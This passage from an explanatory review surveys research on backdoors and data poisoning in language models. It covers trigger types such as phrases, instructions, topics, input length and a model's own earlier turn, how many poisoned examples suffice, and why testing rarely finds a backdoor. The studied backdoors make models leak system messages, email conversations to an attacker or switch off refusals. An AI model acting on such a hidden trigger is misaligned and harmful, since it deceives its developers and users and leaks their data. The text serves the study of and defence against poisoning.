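The attack depends on the publisher knowing roughly what the victim will do. With stand-in pictures similar to the victim's, it succeeded 97.64% of the time, and accuracy on the new task matched that of a clean model. With stand-in pictures of faces, it still succeeded 79.26% of the time, but accuracy fell to 11.5%, too low for anyone to use the system. The victim also has to use the publisher's table for translating the answers. Help Net Security reports no record of the attack in deployed systems.

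### Whether this carries over to language

The LLaMA tests show that backdoors in frozen weights survive prompt tuning, so part of the BadBone result clearly applies to language models. Nobody seems to have shown that a language model's backdoor can stay inactive until a soft prompt is added, but the method doesn't seem to require images. A publisher could simulate prompt tuning on text in much the same way, and a soft prompt, like the border of pixels, is a trained addition to the input of a frozen model.

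The backdoor might be harder to hide in a language model, though. The image classifier performed different tasks, with different classes, before and after prompt learning. A language model uses the same vocabulary throughout, and a buyer can ask it in plain words to sort complaints before training any soft prompt. The backdoor would have to stay inactive under a written instruction but activate under vectors trained for the same task. Those vectors differ from one training run to the next, and the publisher never sees the victim's vectors.

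An attacker who wanted a dormant backdoor would also find more victims among people who adapt models by other methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Dormant Backdoor* that a poisoned pretrained model can behave much like a clean one until somebody fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning then strengthened the backdoor across a range of datasets and fine-tuning strategies. If that holds for language models, developers who test a downloaded model before adapting it will have to repeat their security tests on the finished system.

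## How instruction tuning can teach a backdoor

A model can learn a backdoor from poisoned examples through the ordinary training loss. How well it learns the backdoor depends partly on what the trigger is and on whether the trigger also appears in clean examples.

### Why training links a trigger to an answer

Suppose a developer is training a model to judge film reviews, and the model can already do this fairly well. The data contain 1,000 clean reviews, half of them favourable, and 20 poisoned ones. Every poisoned review is hostile, contains the trigger and has the wrong label "positive". The toy classifier that illustrated soft prompts needs only one more number, c, to show what training does here. Its score for the answer "positive" is now

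s = a·m + b·t + c

As before, m is the review's sentiment (1 or −1), and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Training adjusts a, the influence of the review's sentiment; b, the influence of the trigger; and c, a general leaning towards "positive". If a is 3 and b and c are still 0, the model gives a poisoned review's label a probability of only 5%, so the poisoned reviews have a high loss.

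Training could reduce that loss by raising b or c, or by lowering a. The table shows the sum of the slopes for each group of reviews, which measures how strongly the group pushes each number.

| Number | Push from the 20 poisoned reviews | Push from the 1,000 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| b, influence of the trigger | 19 upwards | None |
| a, influence of sentiment | 19 downwards | 47 upwards |
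| c, general leaning | 19 upwards | None at first, 18 downwards once c reaches 0.4 |

The clean reviews have a stronger effect on a than the poisoned ones do, so the model continues to judge reviews by their sentiment. They also keep c from rising far, because a high c biases the model towards "positive" and makes it misjudge clean hostile reviews. But no clean review contains the trigger, so nothing keeps b from rising. By the time b reaches 6, the loss on a poisoned review has fallen from about 3 to 0.05, and the poisoned reviews hardly change a and c any more.

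Clean examples can counteract the backdoor if some of them pair the trigger with ordinary answers. A trigger therefore works best if it is common in the poisoned examples and rare everywhere else.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, derived the slope for a similar classifier that counts words. If the trigger appears x times in an example labelled "positive", the slope of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight is

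∂L/∂b = −x / (1 + e^s)

An example therefore teaches the trigger fastest if it repeats the trigger and if the model would otherwise give the opposite answer. The team used this formula to select poisoned examples for real language models. On unfamiliar tests of toxic-language detection, the attack worked 70.7% of the time with the selected examples and 37.7% with random ones. On unfamiliar sentiment tests, however, it worked 83.8% of the time with random examples and 69.2% with the selected ones. The word-counting classifier is thus a useful but rough guide to what a language model learns.

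### A phrase in the input

For their main experiment, Wan and colleagues tuned Google's T5 models, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, on ten datasets, half about sentiment and half about toxic language. They poisoned five of the ten. The trigger was the name of a film character. The target behaviour was to label any text containing the name favourably, for example by classifying a hostile review as positive or a threat as harmless.

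The team then tested the models on 13 datasets not in the training data. When trained on enough poisoned examples, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all the hostile texts that contained the name. Their accuracy on ordinary inputs did not drop.

Correct labels made the attack weaker, as the formula predicts. With 100 poisoned examples, the models misjudged 92.8% of triggered texts when the examples had wrong labels and 55.6% when they had correct ones. The weaker attack still matters because someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong with those examples.

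Other phrases worked about as well, including an insult to an actor, which the models learned to treat as praise. A hundred examples were enough to override the phrase's meaning from pretraining. The team also reversed the effect of the character's name, so that models judged texts unfavourably, with a success rate of 81%.

The models learned the trigger later than the ordinary task. The attack worked 21.4% of the time after two passes through the training data and 92.8% after ten. Accuracy on the ordinary task was only 4.5% lower after two passes than after ten. This order makes sense because clean examples make up most of the average loss, and the poisoned ones stand out only once the model has learned what the right answer would normally be.

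### The instruction itself

Xu and colleagues changed only the instructions in the poisoned examples, keeping the texts and their correct labels. In their most effective version, the new instruction still described the task sensibly, so a person checking the data would see a reasonable question with the right answer. But every example with the new instruction had the same label, so the wording of the instruction predicted the answer.

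The team tested FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, on four tasks: judging film reviews, detecting hate speech, naming the emotion in a tweet and sorting questions by type. Instructions that ChatGPT wrote for the attack had an average success rate of 95.4%. Clean accuracy was within 0.7 points of an untampered model's on every task. The attack also worked on LLaMA 2 and GPT-2.

To test whether triggers work especially well in instructions, the team made similar changes to the texts in some experiments and to the instructions in others. These are the average attack success rates on the four tasks.

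| Change | Made to the text | Made to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rare word | 17.1% | 22.8% |
| Adding a fixed sentence | 21.2% | 35.6% |
| Rewriting in a biblical style | 17.3% | 88.1% |
| Rewriting with an unusual sentence structure | 45.9% | 85.8% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models pay more attention to instructions than to the texts that follow. That may be true, but the two rewriting tests exaggerate the difference, because one rewritten instruction can appear word for word in every poisoned example, whereas 100 reviews rewritten in a biblical style share only that style. The fixed sentence gives a fairer comparison because its wording is the same in both places, and there the gap is 14 points. When the sentence replaced the whole instruction, the attack success rate rose to 65.6%, probably because there was no ordinary task description left to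 weaken its effect.

Models that had already learned to behave as assistants were harder to poison. On three of the tasks, attacks succeeded 83% to 97% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 base model and 46% to 76% of the time against its chat version. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning from human feedback can weaken backdoors. But the chat model had this training before it was poisoned, so the comparison doesn't show whether the training would remove a backdoor that a model had already learned.

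An attacker can easily use this kind of trigger on a public chatbot, where users write their own instructions. Like ProAttack's trigger, it is less useful where a company writes the instruction, as with a hate-speech filter.

### A topic

Sometimes the attacker wants ordinary users to set off the backdoor without knowing it. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used a topic as the trigger. The model learned to answer questions about that topic as if the user had added a request such as "be negative about this".

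The poisoned examples paired questions about the topic with slanted answers. An OpenAI model wrote these answers with the extra request in its prompt, but the team left the request out of the training examples. To reproduce the answers, the model being trained had to learn the slant without seeing the request.

The team replaced 1% of the 52,000 Alpaca records with such examples and tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the resulting set. They then asked the model 200 new questions on each topic and had ChatGPT rate whether the answers were negative.

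| Topic | Clean model | Poisoned model | Clean model with an open request to be negative | OpenAI model with an open request to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 21.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 25.5% | 34.0% |

The last column is a better standard for the poisoned model's rates than the higher rates for wrong labels. The poisoned answers came from that OpenAI model, and the request asked for a subtle slant, so even a perfect imitator would have produced clearly negative answers only about as often as the last column shows. The poisoned model came close to that rate on all three topics. It was also more negative than a clean model that had received the request openly.

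Two comparisons show that the model had learned a link between the topic and the slant. In the first, adding honest answers about the topic to the training data left the share of negative answers almost unchanged. The second comparison used AutoPoison, a method from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) that pairs the slanted answers with random questions instead of questions about the topic. It produced negative answers 10.5%, 34.5% and 22.0% of the time on the three topics, so the attack worked much better when the poisoned examples were about the topic.

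The slant lowered the quality of the affected answers. GPT-4's average rating of answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, while its average rating of answers to general questions hardly changed (5.1 before and 5.0 after). A developer who tested only general questions would miss the problem. Yan and colleagues read some of the answers and found the bias hard to spot without consulting other sources.

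### The length of the input

A trigger can be independent of a text's meaning and wording. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when the input reached a certain length. A language model receives each token's position along with its meaning, because without information about order it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The positions also indicate the input's length, which training can link to an answer like any other feature.

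The team tested four open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, including a version of Olmo 3 that had finished instruction tuning. In the main test, the models sorted news articles into four categories, and the poisoned examples were normal texts of the chosen length, given the attacker's label. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time on every model. A clean model puts about 25% of articles in the attacker's category, so the backdoor raised the rate by at least 71 percentage points. On Google's Gemma 3, clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.0% in one version of the attack.

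Long articles might differ from short ones in vocabulary or style, so the team checked whether the poisoned Gemma model was responding to length by giving it short articles and changing only the position numbers. With normal numbering, the model put 24.2% of these articles in the attacker's category. Doubling the gaps between positions raised this to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Neither adding the same amount to every position nor adding filler tokens that the model ignored had any effect. The trigger was therefore the distance between the tokens the model processed, and the words made no difference.

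When a backdoor is triggered by text length, ordinary data will contain some clean texts of the triggering length. To test how much these weaken the backdoor, Wen and colleagues added 100 of them with correct labels. A backdoor that responded to any input above a minimum length still worked 94.9% of the time. One that required an exact length worked 78.1% of the time, because the added texts were counterexamples at the only length that triggered it.

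The attack worked just as well, with success rates of 100%, when the team trained a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. LoRA had weakened ProAttack, whose poisoned examples have correct labels. Wen and colleagues used wrong labels, so their result supports the idea that a small set of trained parameters can learn a backdoor if fitting the labels requires it.

### An earlier turn of the conversation

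When a user sends a new message, a chatbot rereads the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that puts the trigger in one of those answers. The attacker first asks an innocent question whose answer is likely to contain the trigger, a certain uncommon word. If the model uses that word, it will comply with a harmful request in the attacker's next message. Neither of the attacker's messages has to contain the trigger, so a filter that reads only what users write will miss it.

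The training data had pairs of conversations that were alike except that one contained the word in its first answer. In that conversation, the second answer complied with a harmful request, while in the other it refused. This left little besides the word for the model to associate with compliance.

With 5% of the training examples poisoned, attacks on the four models succeeded 84% to 100% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues counted only conversations in which the model had used the trigger word, and these made up 22% to 60% of the total. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives an overall success rate of 22% to 56% in the main test. The researchers say that better opening questions make models use the word almost every time, and that they chose weaker ones to get enough conversations without the trigger for comparison. A well-prepared attacker might therefore achieve the 84% to 100%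 rates.

Those comparison conversations also show that the link was less exact than the team intended. After an unrelated first question, the poisoned models refused 98% to 100% of harmful requests. When the first question was meant to produce the trigger word but didn't, a version of Gemma refused only 83%. The model probably learned to react to the subject of the conversation as well as to the trigger word.

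The tests had only two turns, with the harmful request straight after the trigger, so they don't show whether the backdoor would still work after a longer conversation.

### Spread to other tasks

An attacker who can poison the examples for only a few of a model's tasks may still affect its other tasks. Xu and colleagues' backdoors spread to 15 other datasets, which covered tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the target answer from the original task. For example, a model that had learned to answer "yes" to a question about a film review might also answer "yes" to a question about two unrelated sentences. The result therefore shows that a fixed answer can spread, but not that the model can work out what a similar attack would look like in a new task.

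Wan and colleagues made a harder test, in which the trigger was supposed to spoil a model's work on any task. They trained on 756 tasks and tested on 119 others, including question rewriting and title generation. In the poisoned examples, the right answer was simply the trigger phrase. With the total fixed at 756 poisoned examples, the result depended heavily on how many tasks they came from:

| Number of poisoned tasks | Fall in average score when the trigger appears |
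|---|---|
| None | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 10.6 points |
| 18 | 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the training run |
| 36 | 42.9 to 46.0 points |

The clean model also lost 8.1 points, because inserting the phrase into a text can make the expected answer wrong. So poisoning two tasks had almost no effect on other tasks. A model that sees the trigger in only two kinds of task can learn that it matters only in those, but if the trigger appears in many kinds, the simplest rule that fits the data is that it matters in every task.

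On new tasks, the models often wrote a single character or stopped at once, and their answers averaged two characters. They seldom showed the behaviour in the training examples, which was to repeat the trigger phrase. This result would satisfy an attacker who wanted to cause a failure, but not one who wanted a particular answer.

Larger models may be more vulnerable to poisoning, a concern that *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also raises. In the film-character experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended mistakes as the 770-million-parameter one. Xu and colleagues also found that their larger FLAN-T5 models were usually easier to poison. But when Wan and colleagues tried to worsen performance on every task, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest lost 25.0. Larger models seem to be better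 at learning whatever patterns the data contain, which can include answering ordinary tasks normally.

### Changes to the trigger

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, measured what happens when the trigger used after training differs from the one used during training. The trigger was a short, harmless-looking phrase at the end of film reviews, and all the labels were correct. They tested only sentiment classification, mainly on a small FLAN-T5 model with 80 million parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to a modern assistant.

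With the phrase in its usual place, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time. Moving it to the start of the review lowered the rate to 67.9%, and moving it to a random place lowered the rate to 35.2%. The model had learned the phrase's position as well as its words. When the team instead trained the model with the phrase in a fixed position inside the review, the backdoor succeeded at least 83% of the time wherever the phrase appeared.

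Using only one of the phrase's three words lowered the success rate to 20.9%. A clean model makes the same mistake about 10% of the time with the full phrase, so the single word had little effect. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered the success rate much less. In a test with a different phrase and a model trained on more reviews, the original phrase worked almost every time, and versions with a synonym worked 67% to nearly 100% of the time. The model evidently responded more to the phrase's meaning than to its exact wording. This helps the attacker if a filter blocks the original phrase, but it also lowers near-trigger accuracy, since an innocent user might write a similar phrase.

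Xu and colleagues also had high success rates after cutting off up to 90% of a trigger instruction that they had first encoded or compressed, in some cases into what looked like a random string of characters. This seems to conflict with the results above, but a piece of such a string still identifies a poisoned example because it appears nowhere in clean data, whereas a single common English word also appears in clean reviews, where the model learns to treat it normally.

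The backdoor learned from short film reviews also worked on other kinds of review, though less well. The attack succeeded 72.9% of the time on longer film reviews, 77.5% on product reviews and 85.0% on reviews of local businesses. Changing both the kind of review and the position of the trigger phrase lowered the success rate more than either change alone. On the business reviews, moving the phrase to the start cut the rate from 85.0% to 23.1%. An attacker who can't predict how the trigger will appear in the model's input should therefore expect much lower success rates than those in most papers, where the trigger is tested exactly as it was used in training.

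### Spread to other languages

If a model represents the same idea similarly in several languages, a backdoor in one language might also work in others. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *TuBA* using BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, and instructions in 12 languages. They poisoned a fifth of the examples in one or two languages. During testing, they translated the trigger sentence into each of the 12 languages.

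The attack nearly always worked in the poisoned language, but its success in other languages varied a great deal. With Portuguese and Vietnamese poisoned, the model responded to the trigger with a fixed hateful sentence 71.3% of the time on average, and more than 98% of the time in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. Making the model advertise a brand was harder, because it had to write a suitable answer in the user's language. With Spanish and Indonesian poisoned, this worked more than 95% of the time in English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese, but it did not transfer well to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Thai. None of those five is among the pretraining languages that He and colleagues list for BLOOM. A backdoor seems to transfer only to languages the model knows well enough to connect with the poisoned one.

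On OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much more capable model, He and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 99% across 26 languages. In tests for their survey, Li and colleagues found that cross-language transfer failed completely on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Both results fit the idea, which He and colleagues support, that more capable models share more between languages. But the models in the two studies differ in more than size, and Li and colleagues warn that the success of attacks in general depends on the model and does not rise steadily with scale. A developer therefore can't assume that a small model is safe from cross-language backdoors or that a large one will be vulnerable in every language.

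### Whether the target behaviours matter

Much of this evidence concerns wrong labels for film reviews, which hardly seem dangerous, but Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that the content of a short answer has little effect on how often a backdoor works. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model to write either of two toxic strings, or a meaningless code in place of each. All four backdoors worked 93% to 96% of the time.

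Writing a fixed string is much easier than doing harmful work that depends on the situation. The slanted answers about politics are closer to a real harm, because the model had to apply the slant to questions it had not seen. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained BLOOM to refuse reasonable requests with a plausible excuse. When they poisoned the Spanish and Indonesian training data, the model gave English excuses more than 80% of the time in six languages. Yan and colleagues used a harmless line of Python as the target for an attack on programming assistants, so that experiment can't show whether a model would write malicious code that fits into a user's program.

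Wen and colleagues used a backdoor to make a model reveal its system message, the instructions that a company gives its chatbot and may want to keep secret. The backdoor worked on messages that were not in the training data, including random strings, so the model was copying the current message rather than reciting a memorised one. The attack worked 75% of the time at one token above the chosen length and every time at three tokens above it. But it also worked in over half of the tests at one token below that length, so a user could easily set it off by accident.

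This backdoor partly survived further training. After the team fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.6%, too close to a clean model's to reveal the backdoor. The backdoors that Xu and colleagues made were more durable, with success rates of 74% to 100% after further training on another of the four datasets, but they only made the model output a fixed label.

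The most serious target was a tool call that would email the user's conversation to an attacker. Wen and colleagues again used conversation length as the trigger, so an innocent user could set it off by continuing to chat. The model wrote the call with the correct text in 1% of short conversations and 75% of the longest ones. The longest group had only 32 conversations, and the team checked only the first 30 tokens of the copied text. The experiment sent no emails, and an application that requires users to approve each message would give them a chance to stop the leak. Wen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept rather than a reliable way to steal data.

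The harmful commands from Syros and colleagues' coding agents come closer to real damage, but the attacker in that experiment also ran the training. For an attacker who can only add examples to someone else's instruction data, the strongest evidence of serious harm is still the leaked system messages, the emailed conversations and the refusals that a single word could switch off. All of these results came from open models, in tests that the researchers had designed around the trigger.

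## How many poisoned examples are enough

Researchers used to describe a poisoning attack mainly by its poisoning rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier work used rates of 5% or lower, to represent an attacker who can influence only a little of someone else's data. A larger dataset is safer if an attack needs a certain rate, because the attacker has to supply more poisoned examples to reach it, but not if the attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples, regardless of dataset size.

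| Examples in the dataset | Poisoned examples at a rate of 1% | Poisoned examples at a rate of 0.1% | 100 poisoned examples as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 2,152,112 (Olmo 3 Instruct) | 21,521 | 2,152 | 0.005% |

A dishonest contractor could hardly write 21,521 bad records without anyone noticing, but might manage 100.

### Fine-tuning on more and more clean data

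Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data and the number of poisoned examples separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which were harmful requests with a trigger and a compliant answer. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

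The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo. When Souly and colleagues trained it to switch from English to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the largest dataset, 90 examples are 0.09% of the total. The backdoor that switched off refusals took more examples on GPT-3.5-turbo than on Llama. They can't tell why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

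A rough calculation shows why the number can matter more than the rate. Suppose a developer goes through N examples once, in batches of B, and k of them are poisoned. Training then takes N/B steps, and on average poisoned examples make up k/N of each batch. Multiplying the two gives the total weight of the poisoned examples over the whole run:

(N/B) × (k/N) = k/B

The amount of training data, N, cancels out because adding clean data lowers the share of poisoned examples in each step but increases the number of steps. The calculation assumes that training on clean examples doesn't undo the effect of the poisoned ones, which is reasonable if the clean examples never contain the trigger.

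Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results for the language switch on GPT-3.5-turbo:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an attacker would need about 17% more poisoned examples to keep the success rate at 80% as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The formula is a better guide to this trend than to the actual counts. With the constants as printed, it gives 32 and 37 poisoned examples for these dataset sizes, fewer than the 50 to 90 that the team measured. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

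The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the size of the dataset did. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker who only supplies data therefore can't know exactly how many poisoned examples will be enough.

The order of the training examples also mattered. The attack worked best when the team scattered the poisoned examples at random among the clean ones, as happens when a developer shuffles a dataset. When the poisoned examples came at the end, 100 or more were enough, but 20 were too few. The earlier clean training had apparently made the backdoor harder to learn, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Poisoned examples at the end had little effect if the learning rate fell during the run. Placing the poisoned examples at the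 start mostly failed because later clean training gradually removed the backdoor.

Small numbers of poisoned examples also produced precise backdoors. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger. It refused every harmful request with no trigger and 93% of those with a similar but wrong one. Its score on a test of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but the score of a model fine-tuned without poison fell to 50%, so the drop seems to have come from the ordinary fine-tuning data.

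### 250 documents in pretraining

Souly and colleagues tested the same idea on far more data by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable. An increase of 50 already means visibly worse text.

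At every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity after the trigger by more than 200, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which would be about 155,000 documents of the same length for that model.

The larger models were also trained on more clean text, so if they learned backdoors more readily, this could have hidden a weakening effect of the clean data. The team therefore also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. In charts published by Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, the models began producing gibberish after roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of text.

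Souly and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The success of a language-switch backdoor again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when they were concentrated in fewer batches. They suspect that a model needs some number of successive updates on poisoned data, which the k/B calculation ignores.

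### When clean examples create the backdoor

Clean data made little difference in these experiments. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can make a backdoor stronger, and that some poisoned examples have no effect without it.

Their main experiment relied on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't show the trait. This requires both models to start from the same weights. To make the poisoned examples, the team told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users with a certain first name. They kept only answers made up of numbers, so these examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the ordinary model continued similar lists for users with other names or no name.

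A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when an ordinary question came with the name, and never when it didn't. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because a model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture still gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

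A small regression with made-up numbers illustrates how clean data can have this effect. Suppose a model predicts the strength of a trait from two features:

trait = w₁ × task + w₂ × trigger

In the poisoned data, the task feature is 3, the trigger feature is 1 and the trait is 1. The task feature is larger because the number lists take up most of each example, while the trigger is only a name. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit this data perfectly. If training tends to make small changes to the model, it will reach the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The model has then mostly linked German to number lists, so for an ordinary question with the name, where the task feature is 0 and the trigger feature is 1, it predicts a trait of only 0.1.

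If we add clean examples in which the task feature is 3, the trigger feature is 0 and the trait is 0, the model can fit them only if w₁ = 0. The poisoned examples then require w₂ = 1, so the trigger alone gives a trait of 1. Clean examples of an unrelated task would not have this effect, because they would not constrain w₁, which could stay at 0.3.

The regression in Clarke and colleagues' paper has the same structure. It gives the fraction L of the trait that appears with the trigger alone:

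L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. With only 500 poisoned examples, L can't rise above 0.25, however much clean data the developer adds.

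The experiments also showed that the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, while 500 made the model answer in German 18.0% of the time. The result also depended on how similar the clean data was to the poisoned lists. When the team replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the model never answered in German.

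Clarke and colleagues treat their regression formula as a simplified hypothesis, and some results don't fit it. Gemma 3, a smaller model, learned the backdoor without any clean data when it had at least 50,000 poisoned lists. Too much clean data could also weaken the effect. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest success rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. At 200,000, most batches contained no poisoned list. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor survived even among 400,000 clean ones.

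The effect also appeared outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, 600 poisoned examples paired a first name with outdated names of birds. Training on these alone made Qwen answer general questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time when the name was present. Adding 20,000 clean examples with current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%. The true rates are probably lower, because the model used to judge the answers was lenient. When the researchers checked 220 of its positive verdicts on Gemma's answers, they agreed with only 55.5%.

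The evidence for a harmful trait is weaker. The poisoned examples in that test showed a model cheating on simple tasks under a system message with instructions to cheat. Clean examples raised the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 6.7% to 15.7% under the same system message. Each figure is the highest rate in its run.

These findings are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, whose fine-tuning datasets always included similar examples without the trigger. These examples showed the models what difference the trigger made. For the backdoor that switched off refusals, they were harmful requests followed by refusals, and for the language switch they were questions answered in English. An attacker who adds records to a developer's dataset may not need to write such examples, because the developer's own data supplies them.

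Clarke and colleagues point out that safety checks could therefore miss a poisoned batch of data. A developer might train a model on a doubtful batch alone, find nothing wrong and add the batch to the full dataset, where it creates a backdoor. Testing a model trained on the combined data would be more reliable.

Clean data can still protect a model when the unwanted behaviour has no rare trigger, because every clean example then teaches the opposite of the poisoned ones. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* gives this reason to explain why the success of one such attack depends on the poisoned share of the data. In an example that Clarke and colleagues cite, a model almost entirely stopped picking up a general bias once a quarter of its data came from an unbiased source.

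### Harder behaviours and better examples

Behaviours harder than switching languages or writing gibberish seem to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to make hidden tool calls. The experimenters counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached this level, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

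This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. It also shows that the number needed depends on the attack. If InstructGPT's contractors each wrote about 325 examples, one contractor could have supplied enough poisoned examples for the language switch but not for the hidden tool calls.

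Low rates also failed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which poisoned the pretraining data and then put the models through the later training stages. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the trigger produced the target behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of the test prompts. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it did so on at most 1.4% of prompts. Each result comes from a single training run, and the later stages may have weakened backdoors that the models learned in pretraining.

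The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which the number of poisoned examples, the trigger, the target behaviour and the clean data stayed fixed. Across three such set-ups, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples were poisoned. Most experiments choose the examples at random, so they may overstate how many a careful attacker needs. Wan and colleagues' formula for selecting examples had a similar benefit in some of their tests.

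### Model size

Larger models might need fewer poisoned examples because they generally learn more from each one. Souly and colleagues cite Bowen and colleagues (2024), who concluded that larger models are more susceptible to data poisoning. The pretraining charts partly support this. The smallest model began producing gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest after about 100 to 125. That difference is modest given that the models differ more than twentyfold in size, and 250 documents were enough for all of them.

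Fine-tuning results are less consistent. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model began to answer in German after training on about 500 poisoned lists, while the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model needed a few thousand. Without clean data, however, the smaller Gemma model was easier to poison, and even 100,000 poisoned lists had little effect on Qwen. The two models come from different companies and the team trained them with different settings, so size may not explain either result.

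Li and colleagues warn that attack success does not rise steadily with model size, partly because attacks that edit a model's weights directly had worked on older models but were much less effective on recent open ones. Editing weights is different from training on poisoned examples, so this doesn't contradict Bowen and colleagues, but it does suggest that how a model was built can matter as much as its size. Li and colleagues also note that the same attack may work very differently on a base model and on its instruction-tuned version.

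Apart from GPT-3.5-turbo, all the models in these tests had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers built the poisoned datasets themselves. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

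## Whether tests and further training find or remove a backdoor

Suppose a trigger turns up by chance in one test prompt in a million, and a team tests its model on 10,000 prompts. The probability that none of them contains the trigger is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

so the team would miss the backdoor 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including the trigger even once, it would need about three million prompts.

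Including the trigger isn't enough, because the backdoor also has to work on that prompt and the tester has to recognise the answer as bad. If p is the share of test prompts with the trigger, a is the attack success rate and d is the chance that the tester notices a bad answer, the probability of finding the backdoor in n prompts is

1 − (1 − p·a·d)^n

A trigger that is a topic comes up far more often than one that is a made-up word, but the behaviour it triggers may be harder to notice. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a certain politician, the model slants 45% of its answers about him, and a tester notices one slanted answer in ten. After 10,000 prompts, the chance that the tester has noticed any slanted answers is 36%, and a single one looks like an ordinary mistake.

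Tests of general ability don't reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After further training turned the poisoned models into agents, they never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary requests. A defender therefore needs methods for detecting the backdoor itself, and the earliest place to look is the training data.

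### Checking the training data

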